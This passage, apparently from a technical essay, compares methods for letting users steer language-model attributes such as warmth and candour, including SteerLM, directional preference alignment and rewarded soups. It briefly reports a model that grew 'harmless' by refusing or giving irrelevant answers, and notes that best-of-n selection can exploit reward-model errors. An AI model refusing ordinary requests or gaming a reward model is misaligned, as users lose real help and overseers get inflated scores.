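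One explanation is that the labels overlap. Helpfulness and correctness scores are closely correlated, so a model trained without the correctness label could still learn much about accuracy from the helpfulness label. The helpfulness label would be a much poorer substitute for the complexity or verbosity label.

The 0.014 drop may also be noise, in which case it needs no explanation. The paper gives a single figure for each model, with no repeated training runs or margins of error. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score near 0.56 has a standard error of up to 0.017 from the choice of questions alone, which is larger than the drop. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more precise than that because they all answered the same questions, but scores would also vary between training runs of the same model. The safest reading is that the table doesn't show separate control of correctness.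 It couldn't have shown separate control of candour either, because TruthfulQA doesn't test for omissions.

### Asking for scores that no reply can have

Sliders let a user choose any combination of scores for any prompt, including combinations that make no sense. For example, a user could ask for a joke with humour set to 0 and helpfulness set to 9, but a helpful reply would contain a joke. A user could also ask for `candour:4,verbosity:0` on a business plan with eleven serious faults, but a reply that states all eleven can't be as short as possible.

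The loss in step 3 doesn't determine what should happen in such cases, because it covers only scores that real replies have received, and no reply to the prompt can have the requested combination. The model will still write a reply, but its content depends on how the model generalises from other examples. Step 4 helps slightly by requesting only combinations that exist somewhere in the training data, but a combination that suits a poem may be impossible for a sum.

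SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the HelpSteer2 paper, gives the model a definite target. They acknowledge that the original method "does not explicitly enforce" the requested scores. The new version starts from Bayes' rule:

P(y | v, x) = P(v | x, y) P(y | x) / Σ P(v | x, y′) P(y′ | x)

P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model would write the reply y, and P(v | x, y) is the probability that the score predictor would give that reply the requested scores v. The sum runs over all possible replies y′. The formula gives higher probability to replies that the model is likely to write and that are likely to have the requested scores.

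Suppose that the café replies were the only four possible, and that the user asked for `warmth:4,candour:4`. With some invented probabilities, the calculation would be:

| Reply | P(y given x) | P(v given x, y) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and candid | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0500 | 78% |
| Warm and evasive | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.0120 | 19% |
| Cold and candid | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0020 | 3% |
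| Cold and evasive | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.3% |

The warm and candid reply rises from 10% to 78%. The evasive reply still gets 19%, despite its poor fit, because the ordinary model generates it so often.

A real model has far too many possible replies to list, so the training works from samples. For each prompt, the original SteerLM model writes ten replies. Each gets a weight

w = P(v | x, y) P(y | x) / Q′(y | v, x)

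where Q′ is the probability that the original SteerLM model would write it. Dividing by Q′ corrects for the fact that this model produces some replies more often than others. The ten weights are then scaled so that they add up to 1. A second set of weights does the same for the model in training, Q, using Q/Q′ in place of the formula above. Training raises the probability of each reply whose share of the target weights is larger than its share of the current ones, and lowers the rest. At the start Q equals Q′, so all ten replies have a current share of 0.1, and a reply with a target share of 0.4 becomes more likely. In mathematical terms, this reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the target.

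The predictor outputs a single number for each attribute. The team turned this number into probabilities with a beta distribution, a curve over a limited range, centred on the predicted score. For a prediction of 2 out of 4, the standard deviation is 0.4 points, so a score of 4 has a very small but nonzero probability.

That detail matters for impossible requests. Since every score has some probability for every reply, the formula always gives a target, and the target favours replies that come relatively close to the request. This improves on leaving the outcome to chance, but the user cannot tell from the target that the request has failed. The division removes any common factor, so the target probabilities would be the same if every value in the third column of the table were a thousand times smaller.

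The missing information is in the sum in the formula's denominator, 0.064 in the example, which is the probability that an ordinary reply would have the requested scores. The average of the weights before scaling estimates this probability. The training files described in NVIDIA's *SteerLM 2.0* documentation already contain the logarithms of the three probabilities needed for each reply. A developer could use the same quantities to warn users that a combination is out of reach. Ten samples would give a rough estimate, and a low sum may only mean that suitable replies are rare, so it would also be worth checking whether any reply came close to the requested scores.

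The formula also determines how the model compromises between attributes, and for warmth and candour the result could be unwelcome. Suppose no reply to a prompt scores 4 on both, but one scores 4 for warmth and 2 for candour, and another scores the reverse. The predictor's scores put both equally far from the request, so the target favours whichever reply the ordinary model is more likely to write. If that model is three times as likely to write the warmer reply, the target gives that reply a probability of 75%. Most assistants are friendly by default, so a user who asked for the maximum of both would tend to lose candour.

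It remains unclear whether SteerLM 2.0 follows requested scores better in practice. In theory the training should cover many combinations of scores, but Wang and colleagues used only one, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2. They measured general quality and did not report whether the replies received the scores requested. The MT Bench grade rose from 8.17 for the original method to 8.28 after two rounds of the new one, while TruthfulQA stayed at 0.59. Length offers a rough check on verbosity, because HelpSteer2 replies average 2.0 for verbosity and 1,493 characters. The SteerLM 2.0 model averaged a similar 1,472 characters on MT Bench, but the ordinary fine-tuned model averaged 1,514 without any scores in its prompt, so the requested score may not explain the length.

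### Would plain words work as well?

A line such as `warmth:4,candour:4` is an unusual way to make a request that a user could write as a sentence. Two later papers compare score lines with words, and words did better in both.

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless. GPT-3.5 sorted the model's replies into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". One version learned from replies that began with these words, and the other from the same judgments written as SteerLM-style scores, such as `harmful:0,helpful:2`. After 20 rounds, the version trained on words produced 49% more replies in the best category and 50% fewer harmful ones. The SteerLM version was asked for the best score on both qualities, but it became less harmful by becoming less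 helpful, declining to answer or writing something irrelevant.

In one sample, a user asked what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, and the SteerLM version replied nonsensically that "your sister is not actually a person who is living in the world". The version trained on words was more fluent, but it said it was sorry to hear about the user's difficult situation and asked to hear more instead of answering. Better labels therefore don't by themselves prevent a warm and evasive reply.

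The experiment is not a fair test of SteerLM as NVIDIA built it, because Dong and colleagues trained larger models, mostly on existing conversations, whereas this model was trained repeatedly on its own output. An ordinary language model also came to assign its text very low probability, a sign that training had gone wrong in some more general way. Still, the difference has a plausible explanation. The phrase "very helpful" appears many times in a language model's training text before fine-tuning starts, but nothing in `helpful:2` indicates that 2 is the highest score. A separate test by Abadal Lloret and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. When they replaced five abstract symbols for levels of toxicity with phrases such as "slightly toxic", the average toxicity of the worst replies fell from 0.148 to 0.082.

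Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of requests in *Steerable by Design*. Their main interest was a new kind of model with a separate input for control signals, but for comparison they also fine-tuned two versions of Pythia, an ordinary model of similar size. One version was prompted with a written instruction to bring in a concept, and the other with a SteerLM-style list of features and their levels. A language model judged the replies to ten instructions for each of 100 concepts, giving 0 to 2 points for how far the concept was present, how well the reply followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The version with written instructions expressed the concepts more strongly than the new model did, and the version with feature lists expressed them less strongly.

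Castillo and colleagues note that this comparison favours the written instructions. The lists also described each concept indirectly, through features from a fixed vocabulary of 844, while a warmth control would name the quality itself. Bringing a concept into a reply is a different task from being kind or telling someone the truth. The result gives reason to doubt that numbers have any natural advantage over words, but it doesn't show how well either would control warmth and candour.

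A developer may not need the special training. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, two small models with far more general training than Pythia, writing the request in the prompt steered about as strongly as Castillo and colleagues' own model, and the replies were better overall. The same kind of prompt had less effect on the weaker Pythia model. Prompting therefore seems to work better as models get better at following instructions, which raises the standard a score line has to meet. Dong and colleagues didn't compare their humour control with a request to be funny, and the HelpSteer paper doesn't compare its verbosity control with "answer in two sentences".

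Prompts also have cross-effects, as the earlier experiments on accuracy and coldness showed, so they provide a baseline but don't solve the problem. The best remaining argument for a score line is that it could offer fine, repeatable steps. "Be fairly warm" is vague, while a warmth of 3 could have a fixed meaning, tied to examples that people have rated. In the toxicity test, a model kept four settings in the right order, though with very uneven gaps. To justify the extra training, a developer would have to show that a model trained on warmth and candour scores follows such steps more accurately when given scores than when asked in words.

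## Choosing a direction among rewards: directional preference alignment

A SteerLM user names the scores that a reply should have. With directional preference alignment, the user says how much each attribute should count, and training pushes the model towards the replies with the best weighted total. Wang and colleagues developed the method at the University of Illinois and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. (Their first author is Haoxiang Wang, not the Wang who led NVIDIA's HelpSteer papers.)

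### From several scores to one reward

The method starts with a multi-attribute reward model, which reads a prompt x and a reply y and gives one score per attribute:

r(x, y) = (r₁, r₂, …, rₖ)

The developer trains this model to minimise the squared difference between its scores and those in a rated dataset. The user's wishes are a preference vector v = (v₁, v₂, …, vₖ) whose length is 1, so v₁² + v₂² + … + vₖ² = 1. The two combine into a single reward:

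R = v · r = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + vₖrₖ

Training then repeats a loop:

1. Draw a prompt and a preference vector at random, and write the vector in the system prompt (the instructions that a model receives ahead of the user's message).
2. Have the current model write n replies, and score them all with the reward model.
3. Rank the replies by R and discard all but the highest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the surviving replies, each paired with its prompt and its vector.

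Each training example includes the vector, so the model learns which kinds of reply score highest under which vectors. At inference time, the user supplies a vector and the model writes one reply, with no further scoring. Meta used the same training loop, without the vector, for its Llama 2 models.

Suppose a reward model gave three replies to the café plan these invented scores out of 100 for warmth and candour. The last three columns show R for three users, with each user's winning reply in bold.

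| Reply | Warmth | Candour | v = (0.8, 0.6) | v = (0.98, 0.2) | v = (0.2, 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 90.0 | **94.2** | 47.4 |
| B | 70 | 70 | **98.0** | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| C | 35 | 90 | 82.0 | 52.3 | **95.2** |

Vectors of length 1 differ only in their angle. If 0° means that only warmth counts and 90° means that only candour counts, A wins up to about 27°, B wins from there to about 60°, and C wins above that. A user who moved the control from 30° to 55° would see no change on this prompt. With hundreds of possible replies, the steps would usually be smaller.

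### Replies that no weighting selects

Now replace B with a reply D that scores 60 for warmth and 58 for candour. Neither A nor C beats D on both attributes, since A is less candid and C is colder, so D belongs to the Pareto front. Many people would probably choose it. But if w is the weight on warmth and c the weight on candour, D has to pass two tests:

- to beat A, 60w + 58c > 90w + 30c, so c must be more than 1.07 times w
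- to beat C, 60w + 58c > 35w + 90c, so c must be less than 0.78 times w

No positive weights pass both. On a graph of warmth against candour, D lies just below the line from A to C, which has a candour of 62.7 at a warmth of 60. Raising D's candour to 63 would make it selectable, but only within a range of directions about half a degree wide.

As the user turns the control, the reply therefore jumps from A to C at about 42°. A user who asks for equal weights gets C, with a warmth of 35. The same happens during training. Whenever a batch of sampled replies contains some like A and C, step 3 discards the ones like D, and the model never gets to imitate them. (D can still survive in a batch that happens to lack such rivals.)

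Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Wang and colleagues argue that trying all the weightings is enough because it covers "a significant area of the Pareto front". *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) counters that linear weighting "provably fails to capture non-convex regions", which are dents in the front like the one where D sits. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes an evolutionary search that compares whole lists of rewards without adding them up.

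Whether linear weighting is sufficient depends largely on whether a random choice between replies counts as a solution. Tossing a coin between A and C gives an average warmth of 62.5 and an average candour of 60, which beats D on both. When such random mixtures are allowed, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) treats the solutions found by linear weighting as sufficient. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, recommend randomising between two models as a remedy.

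The remedy would do little for the person with the café, who asks once and gets either a kind reply that leaves out most of the bad news or a cold one that includes it. Hayes and Verstraeten (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, make the general point that people often get their whole benefit from a single run of a system, so a good average may not help them. That seems right for advice on a lease, and losing D matters.

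Three of Haoxiang Wang's co-authors later worked on *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which shows that linear weighting can miss part of the Pareto front if a system must act the same way every time. If the system may act at random, linear weighting covers the whole front, but the weights can give poor control over where on the front the system ends up. For instance, in the café example, at the angle where A and C tie, always giving A, always giving C and every mixture of the two have the same combined reward, so no weighting picks out the even mixture.

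Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff weighting, which ranks options by their largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on each attribute. The best score among A, C and D is 90 for both attributes. A falls short by 0 and 60, C by 55 and 0, and D by 30 and 32. With equal weights, D is selected because its largest shortfall, 32, is the smallest of the three.

A developer could use this rule to rank the replies in step 3 and leave the rest of the loop unchanged, but it might not work well. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several non-linear rules with good theoretical properties failed in practice. One difficulty was that noisy reward estimates disrupted PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Ranking finished replies doesn't involve PPO, so it should at least avoid that problem.

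Some evidence suggests that balanced results are the most likely to be missed. Hu and colleagues fitted 100,000 small linear models to three robot-arm prediction tasks, each with a different random weighting. The results clustered around models that did well on one or two tasks and left much of the balanced middle of the front empty, although two specialised algorithms could reach it. But the theory behind this concerns linear models, and by Hu and colleagues' criterion the problem can't arise with only two tasks, so it lends little support to worries about a model trained on just warmth and candour. For such a model, the risk depends on what replies it can write, which nobody can work out from the theory.

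### One angle, one slider

A preference vector over two attributes gives the user only one control, the vector's angle, because its two entries must satisfy v₁² + v₂² = 1. If the user sets the warmth weight to 0.8, the candour weight has to be 0.6 (or −0.6, which would penalise candour).

With warmth and candour as its only rewards, directional preference alignment therefore gives a user a single slider that trades one against the other. The user can move from A through B to C, but can't ask for more warmth with the same candour. In the example code for the released model, which trades helpfulness against verbosity, Wang sets a single angle of −15°, calculates both weights from it, multiplies each by 100, and writes them into the system prompt as `helpfulness*97 + verbosity*-26`.

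Dropping the rule about length doesn't help by itself. If the user doubles both weights from (0.8, 0.6) to (1.6, 1.2), every reply's total doubles and B still wins. The length of v would matter if training also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, as RLHF does. The best trade-off between reward and drift would then multiply each reply's original probability by exp(v · r / β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Doubling v would have the same effect as halving β. A user could then ask for a slight or a strong push in the same direction, so the two weights could be set independently.

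Even so, the two weights might not act independently. Under this formula, a small increase in the warmth weight changes average candour in proportion to the covariance between warmth and candour in the model's current replies. If its warmer replies tend to be more evasive, candour falls even though the user has not changed the candour weight. If warmth and candour are uncorrelated in those replies, changing the warmth weight does not affect average candour, at least for small changes.

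A third reward also adds a free setting, because a vector of length 1 over k attributes has k − 1 free numbers. Suppose the developer adds a reward for brevity. The user could then change the weights for warmth, candour and brevity from (0.40, 0.70, 0.59) to (0.59, 0.70, 0.40), which moves weight from brevity to warmth and keeps the weight on candour at 0.70. The candour of the replies could still change, since a different reply may score highest and a longer one has more room for facts. A user with no interest in brevity would benefit only if they were willing to read longer replies. The drift penalty works in much the same way, as a third reward for resembling the original model.

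### Asking for a direction or a destination

With two attributes, SteerLM lets the user set each score independently, so the user can request a pair of scores that the model cannot achieve. Wang and colleagues criticise SteerLM for this, and they are right that specifying a direction avoids the problem, because one of the available replies always has the highest weighted total.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If every reply the model could write about the café scored below 30 for both warmth and candour, the user would still get the top-ranked one, without a warning.

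A direction also can't specify a moderate amount of something. A user who wants a warmth of 40 and as much candour as possible could enter those scores in SteerLM. With a preference vector, any positive weight on warmth favours more of it, and any negative weight favours less. The user could look for an angle that happens to give a warmth of about 40, but the result would vary from prompt to prompt. At 45°, the user gets B, with a warmth of 70, when A, B and C are available, but gets C, with a warmth of 35, when D replaces B. SteerLM's interface suits this user better, provided that the model's responses actually match the requested scores.

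Both methods need only one model for all settings, while rewarded soups needs a separate model fine-tuned for each attribute and averages the models' parameters.

### Helpfulness against verbosity on Mistral-7B

Wang and colleagues tested directional preference alignment on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used helpfulness and verbosity as the two rewards, so the results are direct evidence only about that pair.

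The team trained the reward model on HelpSteer and on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four replies each, which GPT-4 scored. The reward model has ten outputs. Its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists truthfulness and honesty among them but nothing like warmth. Honesty is the closest to candour, though a reply can be honest in every sentence and still leave out the 96 places. The team averaged honesty and truthfulness with UltraFeedback's scores for helpfulness and instruction-following and called the result "helpfulness", so a user of the finished model can't weight honesty separately.

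The team never gave verbosity a positive weight. Longer replies already tended to score higher for helpfulness, so training for helpfulness alone makes replies longer. They drew the angle at random from −45° to 0° instead. At 0° only helpfulness counts, and at −45° the model loses as much reward for a point of verbosity as it gains for a point of helpfulness. A slider between warmth and candour would need the 90° from (1, 0) to (0, 1), twice the range they tested.

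The starting model couldn't use preference vectors, so the team trained a SteerLM model to generate the first batch, with 80 replies per prompt for various combinations of scores. In later rounds they drew five vectors for each prompt, generated 16 replies per vector and kept the best of each 16. They ran four rounds, at about 60 GPU-hours each. Every round restarted training from the original fine-tuned model. The rounds alternated between two halves of the prompts, so that the model generating the replies hadn't been trained on those prompts. About 15% of the training data was original UltraFeedback replies, included to stop the model from losing other abilities.

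For the main test, the team generated replies to 2,000 prompts at ten angles and scored them with their own reward model. At any level of verbosity, the new model's replies scored higher for helpfulness than SteerLM's. The new model also beat a version of Mistral-7B trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model and doesn't let users adjust the balance between rewards. The new model improved with each round of training.

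Results were more modest on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies to 805 prompts with its own. The new model again did better than SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rate replies differently, and that fitting the reward model closely doesn't guarantee good results with GPT-4 Turbo.

That explanation is plausible, but it is also why the first result should be discounted. A reward model's score is partly real quality and partly error, and choosing the best of 16 replies selects for both. Suppose error accounts for half of the variance in scores among the 16, and both parts follow a bell curve. The winner will score about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, but only half of that lead will be real quality. Fine-tuning then teaches the model whatever the winners have in common,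 including features the reward model overrates, and the next round selects for them again. If the same reward model is used to score the finished model, its errors are counted as progress. DPO had no such advantage, because nobody had selected its training data with that reward model.

SteerLM's weaker result could also partly reflect target scores that were too high. For each of five verbosity levels, the team took the highest helpfulness score at that level in UltraFeedback and asked SteerLM for a reply with that verbosity and helpfulness. That score may be out of reach for many of the 2,000 prompts, since it came from the best reply in a large dataset.

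Candour seems especially exposed to errors of this kind because a model can't score it reliably without checking the facts. If the reward model mistakenly gave warm and evasive replies a high candour score, SteerLM would learn from that mistake as often as it occurred in the data. Directional preference alignment would select for such replies, because a reply that scores well on both attributes wins under almost every vector. The paper warns that the method may worsen the reward model's shortcomings, so a developer would need a separate test of candour.

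### Training rewards to match the preference

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make the results follow the user's weights more closely. Like the earlier method, theirs trains a single model that reads a list of weights p in front of the prompt. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so two attributes again leave one free number.

Training has two goals. The first is to raise the weighted total of the rewards, as in directional preference alignment but with PPO. The other is to bring the list of average rewards close to p itself. The penalty for a mismatch is

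max(0, MSE(average rewards, p) − 0.1)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two lists. At each step, the algorithm calculates how much each goal should count so that, where possible, the update serves both.

A simple simulation shows the purpose of the matching goal. A fisherman has 200 turns and can spend each one fishing or gathering wood, with a 50% chance of success either way, so he can expect about 100 items in any mixture. If wood has a weight of 0.6 and fish 0.4, spending every turn on wood scores 60, an even split scores 50, and fishing all day scores 40. Under linear weighting, even a slight preference for wood makes gathering only wood the best strategy. The models that He and colleagues trained with linear weights tended towards one extreme, while the matching goal produced catches roughly in proportion to the preference.

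For language models, the team makes rewards comparable with the weights by rescaling each reward as (r − mean) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1, which gives an average reply a score of 1. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) therefore describe replies that are one standard deviation below average on both attributes. Taken literally, the matching goal favours poor replies whenever the user wants a balance, and the other goal has to raise the rewards again.

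The team tested the method on Llama-2-7B with two pairs of rewards, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. They fine-tuned the model on a single GPU with weights in steps of 0.1, which gives 11 settings. The table compares the method with Rewards-in-Context (which writes target rewards in the prompt, much as SteerLM does), separate models for five fixed weightings, and rewarded soups. "Order" is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the results fall in the same order as the settings and about 0 if the order is random. "Area" is the hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that a method's results equal or beat, so a larger figure means a better or wider front.

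| Method | Order: humour and helpfulness | Order: harmlessness and helpfulness | Area: humour and helpfulness | Area: harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Model for All* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Separate models | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.10 | 8.91 |

The method's area for humour and helpfulness is more than twice that of any other method. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it is about 10% larger than the next best. He and colleagues claim that their method significantly outperforms all the others on order, but their figures don't support this, because the separate models tie with it on both pairs and rewarded soups tie with it on one. Their method also kept a perfect order on four further sets of weights not used in training, all of which lay between weights that were.

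The team calculated tau from the angle of each pair of rewards, so a tau of 1.00 means only that the balance shifted in the right direction at every step. The steps could be tiny, and one attribute could fall a long way as the other rose. Tau is a good test of a slider that trades one attribute for the other, but it can't show whether two controls are independent.

An experiment with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, isolates the effect of the matching goal. The 11 settings form 55 pairs, and the full method put all but one in the right order (tau 0.96). Without the matching goal, 12 pairs were out of order (tau 0.56) and the area fell from 10.9 to 6.3. With only the matching goal, the order was no better than chance and the area was 1.9. The version without matching uses the same kind of linear reward as directional preference alignment, so its results are a reason to doubt that linear weights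 alone give smooth control. That doubt doesn't fully apply to directional preference alignment, because Wang and colleagues train by selecting the best replies rather than with PPO.

The experiment with three rewards comes closest to two separate controls, because the three weights must add up to 1 and a user can therefore choose only two of them freely. The team compared the weight on each attribute with the reward for that attribute, and found a tau of 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. The average was 0.66, against 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. Some mismatch is expected, because the reward for one attribute also depends on how the user divides the remaining weight between the other two, but it means that a user who raised the weight on helpfulness could not rely on getting a more helpful reply.

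If the weights didn't have to add up to 1, the matching goal could offer two controls even with two rewards. Doubling a preference vector doesn't change a ranking by weighted totals, but (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) would be different targets for matching. As in SteerLM, the user would be setting target scores and could set ones that no reply can reach. He and colleagues did not try this.

None of their rewards measures warmth or candour. The nearest parallel is the pairing of humour with helpfulness, since humour, like warmth, is a matter of manner, but any conclusion about warmth from it is an inference. They also used the same reward models for training and scoring, with no human evaluation, so the scores may exaggerate how good the replies are. The comparison is still fairer than the one on Mistral-7B, because the separate models and the soups were also trained on those rewards.

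The sample replies suggest that changing the weights on helpfulness and humour changes the model's advice. Asked how to get close to a crocodile without being bitten, the model set to pure helpfulness recommended approaching slowly or distracting the animal with food. With equal weights it suggested enchantments and leather armour, and with pure humour it proposed a really big hat. The model did not tell the user to stay away from crocodiles in any of the three replies. In another sample, with a helpfulness weight of 0.97, a user asked which fruits are good for someone with low potassium, and the model listed bananas, berries, apples, oranges and grapes. The team rates this above a vaguer reply from Rewards-in-Context because it gives the list the user requested, but apples, grapes and most berries contain fairly little potassium.

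## Mixing the parameters of specialised models: rewarded soups

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each reward, then averaged the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wanted. The user's setting therefore changes the model's parameters, whereas in SteerLM and directional preference alignment it goes into the prompt and the parameters stay the same.

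### One starting model, two specialists

For warmth and candour, the recipe would be:

1. Take a model that already follows instructions. Call its parameters S.
2. Make two copies. Train one by reinforcement learning on warmth alone, which gives parameters W, and the other on candour alone, which gives C.
3. When the user picks a number λ between 0 and 1, calculate (1 − λ)W + λC for every parameter and run the resulting model.

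If a parameter is 0.30 in the warmth specialist and 0.10 in the candour specialist, an even mix sets it to 0.20. The mixture is a single model the same size as each specialist, so it writes replies just as fast.

Suppose the user with the café plan tries three settings. At λ = 0, the warmth specialist answers. Its training rewarded sympathy regardless of whether the reply mentioned the 96 places, so it mentions them only if the starting model would have and the warmth training didn't change that. At λ = 1, the candour specialist should mention the 96 places, with however much sympathy its training left. At λ = 0.5, every parameter is halfway between those of the two specialists, and the reply would ideally include both the sympathetic opening and the arithmetic.

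Two specialists again give the user only one slider, because more of one always means less of the other. The limit is easier to see if the mixture is written as the starting model plus two changes:

S + a(W − S) + b(C − S)

W − S is the full change from warmth training, and C − S is the full change from candour training. A soup of two specialists scales the first change by a = 1 − λ and the second by b = λ, so a and b always add up to 1, and an even mix applies half of each change. Applying both changes in full would require a = b = 1, which no value of λ gives.

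### Why averaging parameters can work

A language model's output depends on its parameters in a very non-linear way, so averaging the parameters of two good models could easily produce a bad one. This usually happens when two networks are trained from scratch, because a neuron that detects one feature in the first network may do something unrelated in the other. Two copies of the same trained model start with identical neurons, and fine-tuning changes their parameters only slightly, so their average stays close to both. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training on one of their language tasks to see whether the specialised models would drift too far apart, and the mixtures still worked.

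The method depends on two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity. For either reward R,

R((1 − λ)W + λC) ≥ (1 − λ)R(W) + λR(C)

In words, a mixed model scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the specialists' scores, weighted in the same proportions as their parameters. If the warmth specialist scores 9 for warmth and 4 for candour, and the candour specialist scores 3 for warmth and 9 for candour, an equal mix has to score at least 6 for warmth and 6.5 for candour.

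The other hypothesis is Pareto optimality, which says that the mixtures

{(1 − λ)W + λC, for λ from 0 to 1}

cover the whole Pareto front. No model that the same training could have produced from the same start would then beat the best mixtures on one reward without losing on the other. This is a much stronger claim. If the even mix scored 6.5 and 7, linear mode connectivity would hold, but a model trained directly on the sum of the two rewards might score 7 and 8, and then the mixtures would not be optimal.

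Rame and colleagues prove that the hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified case. They assume that each reward has a single peak, at its own specialist, and falls off with the square of the distance from it:

warmth(θ) = warmth(W) − η‖θ − W‖²

Candour has the same form, with its own peak at C and its own rate η. The best model for any weighting of the two rewards is then a mixture of W and C, and each specialist's share is proportional to the user's weight on its reward multiplied by that reward's η. Halfway between the specialists, each reward has fallen by only a quarter of what it loses over the full distance, so the even mix in the example would score 7.5 for warmth and 7.75 for candour. The assumption is reasonable for small changes, because most smooth functions have roughly this shape near a peak.

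A second proof allows each reward to fall off faster in some directions than in others. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' rates in any direction, and suppose each specialist gives up the same amount Δ of the other's reward. For a user who weights the rewards equally, the bound simplifies, and the best mixture falls short of the best possible model by at most

(Δ/4) × ((M − 1)/(M + 1))²

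The shortfall is zero when M = 1, at most 3% of Δ when M = 2, and at most 17% when M = 10. It arises because a parameter that matters only for candour should come entirely from the candour specialist, but a soup applies the same λ to every parameter. Loosening that rule seems to help. *LiNeS* (2024), which scales the changes differently from layer to layer, reports better results than plain soups on Reddit summaries across the full range of mixtures.

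### The tests on LLaMA-7B

For their language experiments, Rame and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to follow instructions. They then trained the specialists with PPO and low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original parameters fixed and learn a small set of additions to them. For comparison, they also trained separate models on different weightings of the two rewards, which takes much more compute to produce a front.

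In the two summarisation tasks, one reward model scored completeness and the other faithfulness to the source. The next table gives the hypervolume for each task. Rame and colleagues measure it as the area between the front and an ideal point, so smaller is better, the reverse of the convention in *One Model for All*.

| Task | Rewarded soups (2 training runs) | Separate models (many runs) |
|---|---|---|
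| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The separate models did about 8% better on news. The soups did less than 1% better on Reddit posts, which is too small a difference to mean much. This is a good result for soups, because they came close with only two training runs.

Completeness is the reward in the paper closest to candour, since both concern how many relevant facts a text includes. But the outputs were only 16 to 32 tokens long, about one sentence, and summarising a text doesn't involve a user's feelings. The paper's direct evidence about summaries therefore applies only indirectly to advice.

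One set of sample summaries covers an article about vigilante mobs in Malawi who killed people they suspected of being vampires. The completeness specialist's summary includes the killings, the suspicion of vampirism and the no-go zones that the United Nations and the US embassy declared. The faithfulness specialist's summary is only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death", which avoids mistakes by giving very little information. A developer who trained a "candour" specialist on accuracy alone could end up with a similarly evasive model.

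The summaries from the intermediate mixtures also contain a claim that appears in neither specialist's summary. From λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.8, the mobs arrest people, while at λ = 0.9 the authorities do, so at least one version is probably wrong. This is only one article, but it shows that an intermediate model's text isn't simply a blend of the specialists' texts. A developer would need to check facts at the intermediate settings as well as in the two specialists.

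Rame and colleagues also tested soups on technical questions, film reviews and general assistance, again with good results. For these tasks, however, all the reward models rated answers on adequacy and differed only in their architecture and training. Because the specialists were trained on nearly the same reward, these tests provide almost no evidence about rewards that conflict.

### A specialist in friendliness

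The closest test of warmth comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, who trained six specialists in three opposing pairs:

| Quality | One specialist | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Easy enough for a primary school pupil | Only a PhD student in the field would understand |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
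| Style | "friendly, witty, funny, and humorous, like a close friend" | Unfriendly |

Jang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare replies to 10,000 prompts, judging them by only one of the six preferences each time. They then used these comparisons and PPO to train six copies of Tulu-7B, a model based on LLaMA, one for each preference. A user picks one specialist from each of the three pairs, and the software merges the chosen models, which gives eight possible combinations.

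The team tested all eight on 50 open-ended prompts. Judges compared two replies on each of the three chosen preferences, and the reply that did better on more of them won. GPT-4 judged every prompt, and 24 crowdworkers judged a smaller set. The table shows how often the soups won, leaving out ties. The paper's summary table gives a human win rate of 62.5% against prompting, but its detailed counts (92 wins to 75) give 55.1%. The human win rates here are therefore calculated from the detailed counts.

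| Opponent | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no preferences stated | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Starting model, preferences in the prompt | 55.0% | 55.1% |
| One model trained on all eight combinations | 53.0% | 43.8% |

The soups clearly beat a model that was not adapted to the user's preferences. Against the other two baselines, the crowdworkers picked a winner in only 167 and 153 comparisons, too few to distinguish either result from an even split. GPT-4's judgments also differed from the crowdworkers' on whether soups or combined training was better.

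Against prompting, the soups won 62% of the crowdworkers' decisions when the user wanted a friendly reply and 48% when the user wanted an unfriendly one. When GPT-4 judged, the figures were 58% and 52%. Merging in a friendliness specialist may therefore achieve something that asking for friendliness in the prompt doesn't. However, each win also depends on expertise and informativeness, so the two methods' replies could have been equally friendly.

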